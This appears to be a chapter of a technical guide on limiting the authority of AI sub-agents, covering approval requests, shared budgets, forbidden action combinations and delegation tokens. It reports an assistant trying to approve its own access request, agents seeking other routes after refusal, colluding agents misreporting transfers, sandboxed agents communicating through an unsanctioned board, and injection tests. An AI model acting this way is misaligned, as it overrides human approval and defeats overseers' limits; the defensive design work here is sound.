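A sub-agent's mandate should be precise at the start but open to change, because nobody can foresee everything the agent will need. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that plans are often incomplete when an agent receives its authority. The agent may learn that it needs a document only after reading another one. This uncertainty doesn't justify giving the agent access to everything at the start.

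Suppose Harbour House wants a deposit of 1,200 euros, and the booking sub-agent may pay only 1,000. A workable procedure would be:

1. The sub-agent stops and submits a request that names the action, the recipient, the sum, the deadline and the reason.
2. The orchestrator looks for a way to finish within the existing mandate, such as asking the venue for a smaller deposit.
3. If there is none, the policy service checks who has the authority to approve the request. The orchestrator and the role both allow 1,200 euros, but the employee's own limit is 1,000, so the request goes to her manager.
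4. The manager sees the payee, the total and the cancellation terms, and approves or refuses outside the agents' control.
5. An approval creates a new mandate for this one payment, which expires on Friday. The old mandate doesn't become wider.
6. After a refusal, the sub-agent reports back and doesn't try another route.

The last step needs enforcement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal. This helps if the agent finds a way to work without private data, but not if the person objected to the action itself.

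An agent may also skip the request. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes an assistant that could file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala recommends that every approval cover one named action on one named resource, and that anything wider require a new confirmation. For risky requests, the confirmation should require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical security key, to keep the agent from approving its own request.

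Another drawback of permission requests is that people stop reading them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides better evidence. It analysed 290 reports of incidents with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, prompts didn't explain the effects of an action. For example, a prompt to run a short setup script doesn't show what the script will delete.

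More approval prompts can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who receives five requests with one who receives hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one out of habit. This is an illustration, not a measurement. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) lists as a hypothesis for future studies that developers review less closely as requests accumulate. Frequent approval doesn't always mean that people have stopped supervising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

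Sub-agents should ask for approval only for decisions that matter. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some completely. The venue-research sub-agent shouldn't have to ask before opening another website. The invitations sub-agent should ask once, showing the final text and all 20 addresses, instead of sending 20 prompts. If a sub-agent keeps making the same request, an administrator should correct the role.

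*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information even a careful reader needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. "Pay Harbour House 200 euros" looks harmless unless the prompt also mentions that the sub-agent has already paid 1,000. A running total would help, and it matters more when several agents draw on the same budget.

### A mandate in the prompt

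The orchestrator could copy every field of the mandate into the booking sub-agent's brief. This helps because a sub-agent that knows its limits can plan around them and will make fewer requests that the software has to refuse. But the mandate is only an instruction if the payment tool still accepts any payee and any sum.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested such instructions by telling models to prefer the least powerful tool and to try again before using a stronger one. The models then used powerful tools less often, but the effect weakened once the permitted tools began to fail. In the workshop, the 1,000-euro limit would matter in just that situation, when a payment error occurs shortly before the Friday deadline.

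Limits can also be lost without an attack. *MasDrift* (2026) gave teams of agents 600 harmless tasks and tested whether they stayed within what the user had authorized. Relying on the agents to pass the limits down the chain did not preserve them, but checking each high-impact action against the user's original request did, with only a small drop in completed tasks.

The mandate therefore has to be recorded outside the model, where software can check each action against it. To find out whether the software enforces a limit, the employee's administrators can delete the mandate from the sub-agent's brief and have a script attempt a test payment of 1,001 euros. If the payment goes through, the limit existed only in the prompt.

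## Setting ceilings for a whole tree of agents

A payment tool that refuses 1,001 euros enforces one sub-agent's limit. It doesn't limit what several sub-agents spend between them.

Suppose the software gives each of the four sub-agents the orchestrator's limit of 6,000 euros and counts their spending separately. Every grant satisfies the attenuation rule because no child's limit exceeds its parent's, but together the four can spend 24,000 euros. If each starts four more sub-agents on the same terms, those sixteen can spend 96,000 euros. The employee's total exposure, including the orchestrator and all twenty sub-agents, is then 126,000 euros.

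With a limit of *B* per agent, *b* children per agent and *d* levels of sub-agents, the lowest level alone can spend *b*ᵈ × *B*. Giving each child a smaller limit than its parent may not stop this growth. If the limit halves at each hand-over, the first four sub-agents can together spend 4 × 3,000 = 12,000 euros, and the next sixteen can spend 16 × 1,500 = 24,000. The total for each level stops growing only if the limit shrinks at least as fast as the number of agents rises.

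Some delegation systems deliberately leave this problem to the surrounding system. *AIP* (2026) describes signed tokens that carry a budget from one agent to the next. The budget is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance. The software that verifies a token checks that the amount isn't negative, but doesn't add up what the agents have spent. For the workshop, a prepaid card with 6,000 euros on it would enforce the total because the bank keeps a single balance, but a company card with a limit of 50,000 euros would not stop the agents from spending more than 6,000.

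Separate limits work worst when many agents act at once. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, at a company willing to risk 250,000 dollars in total. An alert about rising prices then made all of them more likely to buy. Every order passed its individual check, but the combined orders exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that limit. The total stayed within the limit with ten agents and reached 48 times the limit with a thousand.

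These multiples depend on how strongly the simulated agents reacted to the alert, which Mohammadi chose. But agents seem to react alike. Mohammadi also analysed existing runs from AgentDojo, a public collection of injection tests, in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same external action.

### Dividing the budget

The employee can divide the money before any sub-agent starts. She allots 4,000 euros to venue booking, 1,500 to catering and 0 to both venue research and invitations, and holds back 500. The booking sub-agent's 4,000 euros is the limit for all venue payments combined, and each payment, such as the deposit, still needs its own mandate.

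The general rule covers every parent *A* in the tree. If *A* itself spends *c* and its children have budgets *B*₁ to *B*ₙ, then

*c* + *B*₁ + … + *B*ₙ ≤ *B*(*A*).

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this rule caps the spending of the whole tree. The proof starts with agents that have no children, each of which spends at most its own budget. One level up, a parent and its children together spend at most *c* + *B*₁ + … + *B*ₙ, which the rule keeps within the parent's budget. Repeating this step up to the orchestrator shows that the whole tree spends at most the orchestrator's budget. The proof assumes that software stops each agent at its limit and charges repeated attempts to the same budget. A program can check a planned division of the budget before any agent runs.

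If the orchestrator divides the money as it goes, the software has to subtract what it has already spent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore compares the children's combined budgets with the parent's remaining budget. After the orchestrator has spent 300 of its 6,000 euros on name badges, it can hand out at most 5,700.

*Concordat* (2026) describes a software library for connecting agents. The library subtracts each child's allowance from the parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 500 euros could give its child minus 1,000 and have 1,500 left. The next version fixed this, but the bug is a good test case for any system that splits budgets. *Concordat* also forbids a parent with a limit from creating a child without one.

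The drawback of dividing money is that one sub-agent may hold funds that another needs. If the venue costs 3,400 euros in total, the booking sub-agent still holds 600, even if the caterer needs 100 more than its share. The 500 euros in reserve would cover that shortfall. For a larger one, the booking sub-agent has to return its surplus first, which it can do safely only once no further venue payment is possible.

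### One shared counter

The employee could instead keep all 6,000 euros in one account and have software check every payment against the balance. Money not spent on the venue could then go to catering. But a sub-agent that spends early or carelessly can leave nothing for the others.

A shared counter therefore works better when each sub-agent also has its own smaller ceiling. In one of Mohammadi's simulations, a misbehaving workflow used up so much of the shared budget that a neighbouring one got only 48% of its work through. A sub-budget of 60% of the total raised this to 89%. For the workshop, the employee could allow up to 4,500 euros for the venue and 2,000 for catering. These ceilings add up to more than 6,000, which is harmless as long as every payment must also pass the shared check.

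The shared check fails if it only compares each payment with the current balance. Suppose 1,000 euros remain, the booking sub-agent wants to pay 800 for a second room, and the catering sub-agent wants to pay 700 for dinner. If both payments are checked before either is made, both will pass, even though they total 1,500 euros.

| Step | Counter that only checks | Counter that reserves first |
|---|---|---|
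| Booking asks for 800 euros | 1,000 available, so the software agrees | 1,000 available, so the software sets 800 aside and agrees |
| Catering asks for 700 euros before the first payment arrives | Still 1,000 available, so the software agrees | 200 available, so the software refuses |
| The payments go through | 1,500 euros spent, 500 too many | 800 euros spent, 200 left |

Each of the two requests was valid when the software checked it. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves the general point with an even smaller example: two agents each spend 6 from a budget of 10, and neither can see the other's payment. More careful checks by each agent alone can't prevent this overspending.

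Checking and reserving have to be one indivisible (atomic) step, or another request can arrive between the two. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran concurrent agents against a counter without this protection, and they overspent in all 30 runs. They never overspent when a lock let only one agent use the counter at a time. Khan also collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public software projects. In a wider set of 110 cases, which includes missing features, 11 concerned work that one agent had spread over several others. Khan looked for projects with such problems, so the collection shows that they recur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

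Mohammadi applies reservations to several accounts at once, such as those of the agent, its workflow and the whole company. Each account has a spending limit *B*, with *r* already reserved and *s* already spent. The software allows a new charge *c* only if *r* + *s* + *c* ≤ *B* in every account, and it adds *c* to every *r* in the same atomic step. If the payment succeeds, the software moves *c* from *r* to *s*. If someone cancels the payment, the software subtracts *c* from *r*.

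**Lost replies.** Software can easily cancel a budget reservation too early. Suppose the booking sub-agent sends a deposit of 1,000 euros and the reply gets lost. After a few minutes the software stops waiting and releases the money, and the catering sub-agent spends it. Then the deposit goes through. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show that dividing the budget correctly doesn't prevent this overspending, because the error occurs when the money is released. They keep the money reserved until the payment service confirms the outcome, and write it off if nobody can ever establish what happened. The drawback is that the 1,000 euros may be unavailable for days, possibly until after the venue's Friday deadline.

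**Lost connections.** A divided budget has an advantage over a shared counter when sub-agents run on different systems. If two of them lose contact with the counter, neither can find out whether the other has spent the last 1,000 euros. Zhu and Wang prove that it isn't safe to leave both free to spend the same money. If each has its own share, both can safely keep spending. All four workshop sub-agents run on the employee's computer, so she can choose either method.

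Telling all the agents how much is left isn't enough to keep them within a shared limit. Heng tested this with a team of agents that had 20 commands to share. With neither a live count nor enforcement, all five runs went over the limit, using 57 to 72 commands. A live count lowered the median from 70 to 29, but four of five runs still went over. Software that refused the twenty-first command stopped every run at exactly 20, and fixed quotas of 14 and 6 also kept every run within the limit.

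Neither remedy appeared to hold the team back, although five runs of one task with one model are too few to be sure. In an earlier round of the same study, the software counted something other than the commands the limit was meant to cover, and the limit made no difference at all. Similarly, a workshop counter that records only card payments would miss a venue bill that a sub-agent pays by bank transfer.

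### Ceilings on things other than money

When an agent creates sub-agents, some ceilings on depth, number of agents, time and computing can pass unchanged to each sub-agent, while others have to be divided among the agents or counted across all of them.

| Ceiling | How to set it for a tree | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation depth | Pass it on, minus one at each hand-over | 2 for the orchestrator |
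| Sub-agents started in total | Divide it or keep a common count | 6, of which two are venue research's readers |
| Sub-agents running at once | Keep a common count | 4 |
| Deadline | Pass it on unchanged or make it earlier | Friday at 17:00 |
| Computing cost | Divide it or keep a common count, with reservations | 30 euros, half of it for venue research |
| Irreversible actions | Keep a common count, with a price for each action | One venue, one catering order, one invitation per guest |

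Sibling agents can all have the same number of levels left below them, because none of them uses up another's depth. The limit on the number of sub-agents has to cover the whole tree, because a limit on children per parent multiplies at each level, as the 6,000 euros did. With two levels, four children per agent make 20 sub-agents, and twenty make 420. The employee can divide the total, giving two readers to venue research and no helpers to anyone else. For the number running at once, a shared count is more practical, because a place becomes free whenever a sub-agent finishes. She needs limits on both the total and the number running at once, because with only Claude Code's default of 20 at once, an orchestrator stuck in a loop could start another 20 each time a batch finished.

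**Running time.** Four sub-agents can all work during the same hour, so they need a common deadline rather than fifteen minutes each. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires a child's grant to end no later than its parent's. Durations are riskier because a child can outlast its parent. If every agent gets a fresh hour, a child that starts in its parent's last minute runs for almost an hour after the parent's time is up, and its own child can run even later. A system that measures durations should give a child only the time its parent has left.

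*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. A deadline or a shared cost limit would have ended the exchange. The paper also compares eight widely used agent frameworks and finds that all offered time-outs and step limits, but none ensured that sub-agents' budgets stayed within their parent's.

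**Computing cost.** The budget for running models works like the budget for venues, except that nobody knows the exact price of a request until the model has answered. Software that checks the budget only between requests can therefore let one long answer exceed it. It is safer to reserve the highest possible cost and release what is left afterwards. Khan's default estimate set aside four to six times the actual cost, so a sub-agent might have to wait even when plenty of money was left. The estimate also fails for models that bill for hidden reasoning, so those models need limits from the provider as well. *Concordat* avoids part of the problem by capping the length of the next answer at what remains of the text allowance.

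Counting irreversible actions is misleading, because a cancelled draft order and a signed long-term contract would each count as one. For each action, Mohammadi instead deducts from the risk budget the loss that would probably remain after refunds and other repairs. In the simulation, this loss was 52% of an order's value, and only one order in twenty lost a larger share. At that rate, a deposit of 1,000 euros would use 520 euros of the employee's risk budget.

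Charging by loss also caps how much an attacker can move by splitting one large transfer into many small ones. In the simulation, separate limits let through all of a $1.5 million transfer split this way, while the common risk budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces.

The method depends on accurate charges. When the charges were half what they should have been, 32% of runs exceeded the limit without any warning. Charges that were too high only slowed the work, which people would notice, so it is better to overestimate. The agents must not set the charges themselves, because when colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, 77% of runs exceeded the limit.

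Losses can also depend on one another. If the workshop is cancelled, the employee may lose both the deposit and the catering payment, even if each looked mostly refundable on its own. Mohammadi found that when one event made many recoveries fail at once, the risk budget failed in 59% of runs, and regards this as the main unsolved problem.

The right to take an irreversible action can still be allocated if one sub-agent receives all of it. Only the booking sub-agent may commit to a venue, so two sub-agents can't each book one. But if several agents may write to the guests and each keeps its own count of invitations, they could each invite the same guest.

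### A theorem about chains

*Bounded Agents*, from August 2026, combines several of these ceilings in one model. Its scope narrows at each hand-over by the intersection rule, and its budget sets six ceilings:

*B* = (δ, β, ρ, σ, κ, cost).

The symbols stand for delegation depth (δ), accumulated blast radius (β), irreversible effects (ρ), data sensitivity (σ), combinations across domains (κ) and computing cost. Software outside the model sets the ceilings at the start and tracks what the agents have used. A child's ceilings can't be higher than its parent's.

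Each resource gets a blast radius score between 0 and 1, which measures how much damage an action on it could do. By default, 40% of the score reflects how many people or systems the damage would affect, 40% how hard it would be to undo and 20% how sensitive the data is. In the paper's examples, an entry in one user's calendar scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and an email to an outsider 0.78.

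For an agent *p*, let *R*(*p*) be the resources in its scope, β(*p*) its ceiling and *u*(*p*) the amount already used. The damage it can reach is the set

*BR*(*p*) = *R*(*p*) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ β(*p*) − *u*(*p*)}.

The theorem states that this set never grows along a delegation chain. If *q* is a child of *p*, then *BR*(*q*) ⊆ *BR*(*p*). The proof has four steps:

1. The child's scope is no wider than the parent's, so *R*(*q*) ⊆ *R*(*p*).
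2. The child's ceiling is no higher, so β(*q*) ≤ β(*p*).
3. The child starts with everything its parent has used already on its account, so *u*(*q*) ≥ *u*(*p*).
4. The child therefore has no more left than the parent, and any resource it can still afford is one the parent could afford too.

The same steps apply to the child's own children, and so on down the chain.

Suppose the orchestrator has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.5. It can still change the team document but can't email an outsider. By default, *Bounded Agents* cuts the ceiling to 70% at each hand-over, so a child has a ceiling of 0.7, and the 0.5 already used counts against it. With 0.2 left, the child can change only the calendar entry.

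A careless implementation would break the third step. If the child started with a fresh count and the full ceiling of 1.0, it could email an outsider even though its parent no longer could, which would let the orchestrator get around its own ceiling by starting a sub-agent. If the orchestrator uses more of its budget after the hand-over, the software also has to raise the child's count, or the child may soon have more budget left than its parent.

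The proof also requires each resource to have the same score everywhere in the chain. The theorem is only as informative as those scores, which people assign by judging what would be hard to undo.

**Parallel siblings.** The theorem compares each child with its parent but doesn't add up usage across children, so it doesn't cap the whole tree. Suppose the orchestrator has used 0.2 of its ceiling of 1.0 and starts four sub-agents under the default rule. Each has a ceiling of 0.7 and a starting count of 0.2, which leaves 0.5. Each then changes a different team document, which uses 0.4. All four chains from the orchestrator to a sub-agent now stand at 0.6, and the theorem holds in each. But the tree as a whole has used 0.2 + 4 × 0.4 = 1.8, almost twice the orchestrator's ceiling.

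This is the same problem as the four separate 6,000-euro limits, and it has the same remedies. The software can divide what is left of the ceiling among the four siblings, or count all their consumption against one total. *Bounded Agents* requires the software to update consumption atomically before each action, and a designer who keeps a single count for the session would also bound the siblings. But that protection would come from the count, not from the theorem, which holds with or without it. The 99 delegation scenarios used to test the model are also chains.

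### Forbidden combinations

Dividing a total among sub-agents doesn't limit every risk. For example, one sub-agent might be able to read confidential files and another to email outsiders. Neither can leak a file alone, but the first can pass a file's contents to the second, which can then send them out.

It is safer to assume that any agent in the tree may learn whatever another has read, even if the two sub-agents run separately and seem unable to exchange anything. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the August 2026 report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research on the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face. In that incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

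*Bounded Agents* therefore keeps one record of the kinds of action that have occurred in a session, and checks each new request against that record and the set *X* of forbidden pairs. If *X* contains the pair "read confidential file" and "send mail outside", then once any agent reads a confidential file, no agent can send mail outside for the rest of the session. If each sub-agent had its own record, one could read the file and another could send the mail without either record containing both actions.

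The paper's second theorem gives conditions under which this works. If every outcome the policy prohibits requires a particular pair of actions, and *X* includes at least one such pair for each outcome, then no series of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. To cause one, the agents would have to complete a pair in *X*, and the software would refuse whichever action came second because the first would already be in the record.

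Pairs don't cover every indirect route. An agent could read a confidential file, copy it elsewhere and then send it in an internal message, without sending outside mail. For such cases the paper adds a set *K* of ordered sequences, such as "read, write, send internally". The software refuses any action that would complete a listed sequence, even if the agents did other things in between.

Banning a sequence of actions is more precise than banning a pair, because a sequence takes order into account. If the invitations went out on Monday, a ban on the pair stops every sub-agent from opening a confidential file on Tuesday in the same session, even though Monday's mail can't have leaked it.

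The theorem depends on a complete list. *Bounded Agents* proposes that policy writers name the kinds of action, list the outcomes they want to prevent, derive the pairs or sequences behind each outcome, and calculate the share of outcomes they have covered. A share of 100% covers only the outcomes on the list. If nobody thought of a sub-agent posting the guest list on a public web page, omitting that outcome doesn't lower the share. In the paper's tests, removing just one pair let 39.9% of data thefts succeed.

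The software also has to decide on requests one at a time. Otherwise, if one sub-agent asked to read a file just as another asked to send mail, the software could check both requests against an empty record, just as the two payments were each checked against the same 1,000 euros.

*Bounded Agents* lifts the ban on a pair of actions if the task declared at the start explicitly calls for both. The workshop invitations require an agent to read private addresses and write to people outside the company. If "read confidential file" covers both the guest list and the company's contracts, lifting the ban for the invitations also lifts it for the contracts. The employer's administrators should therefore define reading the guest list as a separate kind of action and leave the ban in place for contracts. They can also write the more dangerous combinations as ordered sequences, since a declared task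 can't lift the ban on those.

The record covers a single session. A sub-agent could copy a contract into its notes today, and another could mail the notes tomorrow in a new session, when the record is empty. To prevent that, the administrators would have to keep the record with the notes for as long as the contract stays confidential.

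## Passing on and revoking credentials

A mandate limits a sub-agent only if the services it calls can check the limits, and most services check a token. The booking sub-agent needs a token before it can pay Harbour House. The orchestrator can forward its own token, have a central server exchange that token for a new one, or make a narrower token itself.

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. This is a particular problem for agents, whose tokens can pass through a model's context, tool results and messages to other agents. Niyikiza (2026) points out in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* that other components can read all three.

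### Forwarding the parent's token

Suppose the orchestrator's token gives access to the employee's mail, files and card until Friday, and the orchestrator copies it to all four sub-agents. This is easy because no extra server has to be online for the hand-over. But anyone who steals the catering sub-agent's copy can read the employee's mail as well as use her card. The payment log can't show which of the five agents paid, and the employee can't revoke one sub-agent's access without cutting off the rest.

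Niyikiza says his draft addresses the problem of credentials being passed on unchanged. His company, Tenuo, develops software for narrowing tokens, so he stands to gain if people narrow them instead.

Forwarding is much safer if the token is narrow. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, is working on a token meant for forwarding. The draft, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), describes a short-lived token for a single transaction inside one organisation's systems. When a request arrives from outside, a token service replaces the outside token with a signed one that contains the user's identity, the purpose and details that must not change, such as the amount. Each internal service passes this token on unchanged.

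A thief can still reuse a stolen transaction token, but only for that transaction and usually for a few minutes at most. Every token has a transaction identifier, which lets an auditor follow a payment through the logs of several services. A service can reject an identifier it has already received, although this is difficult when several copies of the service run without a shared record. The draft forbids services from logging complete tokens, because anyone who could read the log could then use them.

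### Exchanging the token at a server

Under OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, also known as RFC 8693, an authorization server issues the new token. This is the standard by Jones and colleagues that distinguishes delegation from impersonation. For the booking sub-agent, an exchange could work like this:

1. The orchestrator's software sends the server two tokens. The `subject_token` represents the employee, on whose behalf the sub-agent will act. The `actor_token` represents the booking sub-agent.
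2. The request can also name the service where the sub-agent will use the new token, and the scope it needs, which is a list of kinds of access.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. If the employee's token contains a `may_act` claim (a claim is a statement inside a token), the server can use it to check whether this sub-agent may act for her.
4. The server returns a new token, normally with its lifetime. If the granted scope differs from the requested one, the response has to include it.
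5. The orchestrator gives the new token to the sub-agent, which presents it to the payment service.

The orchestrator should make the request itself, because otherwise it would first have to give the sub-agent the broad token. The server should also require the requester to prove its identity. The standard lets each organisation decide whether to require this, but warns that otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

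The resulting token might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "sub": "employee",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "pay-venue",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` claim identifies the employee, and `aud` identifies the service that should accept the token. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. A separate claim, `may_act`, gives permission to act in future. If the request has no actor token, the server can only issue an impersonating token, and the payment log shows the employee but not the agent.

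The payment service can log the whole chain, but under the standard it may base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Suppose the employer wants to refuse any payment token that passed through the venue-research sub-agent, because that agent reads strangers' websites. The payment service can't enforce this rule by checking the inner `act` claims, which record earlier actors, so the authorization server has to enforce it before issuing the token.

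### Whether an exchange narrows anything

RFC 8693 permits the server to narrow the new token's scope, but doesn't require the new scope to be narrower than the old one or even to stay within it. The new token "might be" more narrowly scoped, the request may omit the scope, and the security advice only suggests limits on scope and lifetime.

The standard's appendix has two complete examples, one of impersonation and one of delegation. In both, the new token has the same scope as the old one and expires later, by about 50 minutes in the first and 59 in the second. The exchange does limit each new token to one named service.

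A request can also cover more access than its author intended. If it lists several scopes and several services, it covers every scope at every service. For example, an orchestrator that combines reading files and writing to a calendar in one request also requests permission to write files. Sending a separate request for each service avoids this.

The *Transaction Tokens* draft is stricter. Its token service must keep the new scope no broader than the old one, and must refuse the request if it can't determine the old scope. An organisation that uses plain token exchange can apply the same two rules, but has to add them to its server's policy itself.

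With such a policy, someone who steals the booking sub-agent's token can use it only at the payment service, within the scope the server granted and until the token expires. The authorization server has to be online for every hand-over, and Niyikiza objects that all delegation then depends on it. The objection is stronger for agents that delegate many times a minute or across organisations. The workshop needs only a few exchanges, and the server can refuse any of them.

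### Adding restrictions without a server

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token, the macaroon, designed to be as simple as a web cookie but safer to share. The paper describes cookies as easy to steal, broad in authority and inflexible. Any holder of a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it.

It relies on a keyed hash, a function H that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code for a new text, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the payment service has a secret key *k*:

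1. The service picks an identifier *m*, computes *t*₀ = H(*k*, *m*), and gives *m* and *t*₀ to the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator adds the caveat *c*₁, "pay only Harbour House", and computes *t*₁ = H(*t*₀, *c*₁). The previous code serves as the key.
3. It adds *c*₂, "at most 1,000 euros per payment", and computes *t*₂ = H(*t*₁, *c*₂).
4. It gives the booking sub-agent *m*, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *t*₂, and keeps *t*₀ and *t*₁ to itself.
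5. When the sub-agent requests a payment, the service starts from *k* and repeats the calculation. If the result equals *t*₂ and the payment satisfies both caveats, the service pays.

The sub-agent can add a third caveat, because *t*₂ is the only key it needs to compute *t*₃ = H(*t*₂, *c*₃). It can't remove *c*₂, because that would take *t*₁, which it can't recover from *t*₂. If it deletes the text of *c*₂, the service's calculation ends at *t*₁, which doesn't match the code on the token. Changing 1,000 to 5,000 fails for the same reason. Adding a new caveat that allows 5,000 has no effect, because a payment must satisfy every caveat.

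The protection depends on the sub-agent never obtaining the earlier codes. If the orchestrator leaves its own macaroon in a shared folder, the sub-agent can use it instead. López-Alt (2013) notes in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* that macaroons are bearer credentials. A stolen copy therefore works for the thief within its caveats. The chain of codes also doesn't prove who added a caveat. The payment log can show the token's identifier and restrictions, but not reliably which agent used it.

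Checking a macaroon takes the same secret key as issuing one, so every service that can verify macaroons can also create them. Asor's IETF draft *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) gives this as a drawback. If the mail and payment services shared a key, an attacker who took over the mail service could issue payment macaroons with no caveats. Separate keys prevent this, but then the orchestrator needs a separate macaroon for each service. Another obstacle is that macaroons have no standard. People treat one software library as the standard, but Madden (2024) describes it as quirky and not widely liked.

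### Public-key signatures

Biscuit, a later token format, still allows added restrictions but replaces the keyed hashes with public-key signatures. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but producing one requires the matching private key. The payment and mail services could then both verify the employee's tokens, and an attacker who took over either one still couldn't issue any.

In Biscuit, each part of the token includes a public key for checking the next part. To add a restriction, the holder signs it with the matching private key, includes a new public key for the next part, and passes on only the new private key. To remove a restriction, the next holder would need the old private key, which it never received. Biscuit's restrictions use a version of Datalog, a logic language that allows detailed rules, but every service that checks them has to maintain a logic engine.

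The tokens in Niyikiza's June 2026 draft also use public-key signatures, but each token is tied to a key that belongs to its holder. The orchestrator signs the booking sub-agent's token with its own key and includes the sub-agent's public key. A service that receives a request checks that:

- the holder of each parent token signed the child token below it
- each child is one level deeper than its parent, within the permitted depth
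- no child expires later than its parent
- no child allows a tool that its parent doesn't, or looser limits on the tool's inputs
- each child contains a hash of its own parent token
- the agent making the request has the private key for the last token

The parent token's hash is useful when one orchestrator runs several similar jobs. Suppose the orchestrator also organises a dinner in April and uses the same key for both events. Both parent tokens allow payments to Harbour House. Without the hash, someone could present the workshop's booking token as part of the dinner's chain, and the payment would appear under the wrong event and approvals.

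A thief who copies such a token can't use it without the private key. This offers little protection if the key is as easy to find as the token, for instance in an environment variable that other processes can read. A program outside the model should therefore hold the key and sign the requests. Someone who steals both the token and the key can do everything the token allows until the token expires.

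Services can check these chains offline, using only the public key of the server that issued the first token. However, under the recommended settings, an attacker who captures a signed request could repeat it for about 60 seconds. The draft therefore requires services to remember past requests when an action can't be undone. This means that payments such as deposits need a shared record of past requests, while web searches can still be checked without a server.

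The tokens are signed but not encrypted, and a service may need to see the whole chain. If the catering sub-agent presented its chain to the caterer's ordering agent, the caterer could see that the employee allows up to 1,500 euros for food, which would weaken the sub-agent's position in negotiating a price. The sub-agent should therefore send the chain only to the employer's payment service.

| Method | What a stolen token allows | Who must be online | What the log can show |
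|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding | Everything the parent's token allows | No extra server | The same identity for every agent |
| Exchange | What the server granted, at the named service | The authorization server, at each hand-over | The employee and the current agent, if the request included an actor token |
| Macaroon | Whatever satisfies all the caveats | No server for the hand-over, but the checking service needs the secret key | The identifier and the caveats, without proof of who added them |
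| Key-bound token, as in Niyikiza's draft | Nothing without the holder's key | No server for the hand-over, but a shared record for irreversible actions | The key of every holder in the chain |

The last entry is useful only if somebody records which agent had which key.

### Which of these are standards

Token exchange is the only one of these methods that the IETF has published as a standard. IETF drafts are working documents that last at most six months and can be replaced or abandoned at any time.

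Two drafts are well advanced. The first covers identity and authorization across organisations, which would matter if a sub-agent had to call Harbour House's own systems. It had final approval in June 2026 and was awaiting publication, according to the IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), itself a draft. The IETF's OAuth working group has agreed on the 30 July 2026 version of the second, *Transaction Tokens*, and plans to submit it for approval in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), a separate draft from May, adapts these tokens to agents without defining a new type.

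The rest are proposals by individual authors, and several address gaps in how RFC 8693 records a delegation chain. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard allows nested `act` claims but has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain over several exchanges. Their June draft defines six ways to do this, which differ in how much of the chain a token discloses. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an April draft, proposes a consistent way to identify the acting party in different kinds of token. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a March draft, would add a verifiable `delegation_chain` claim, but it was set to expire on 18 September 2026.

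Other individual drafts propose competing specifications for local narrowing. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026 draft) lets one program sign a narrower token for another without contacting the server, much as Niyikiza's draft does. Asor's draft takes the same approach and is meant to converge with Niyikiza's, so the formats will probably change.

An employer setting up sub-agents now has the most reason to use token exchange, with its own rules on scope and expiry added. Local narrowing may suit a closed system where one team controls both the agents and the services. The individual drafts are too unsettled to rely on for anything that has to work with other companies' software.

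### Approving a single payment

An agent whose token is limited to Harbour House and 1,000 euros per payment can still pay Harbour House ten times before the token expires. Niyikiza's draft doesn't prevent this, since it limits tools and their inputs but not the number of calls. A token that services check offline also can't be used to track a budget shared with other sub-agents.

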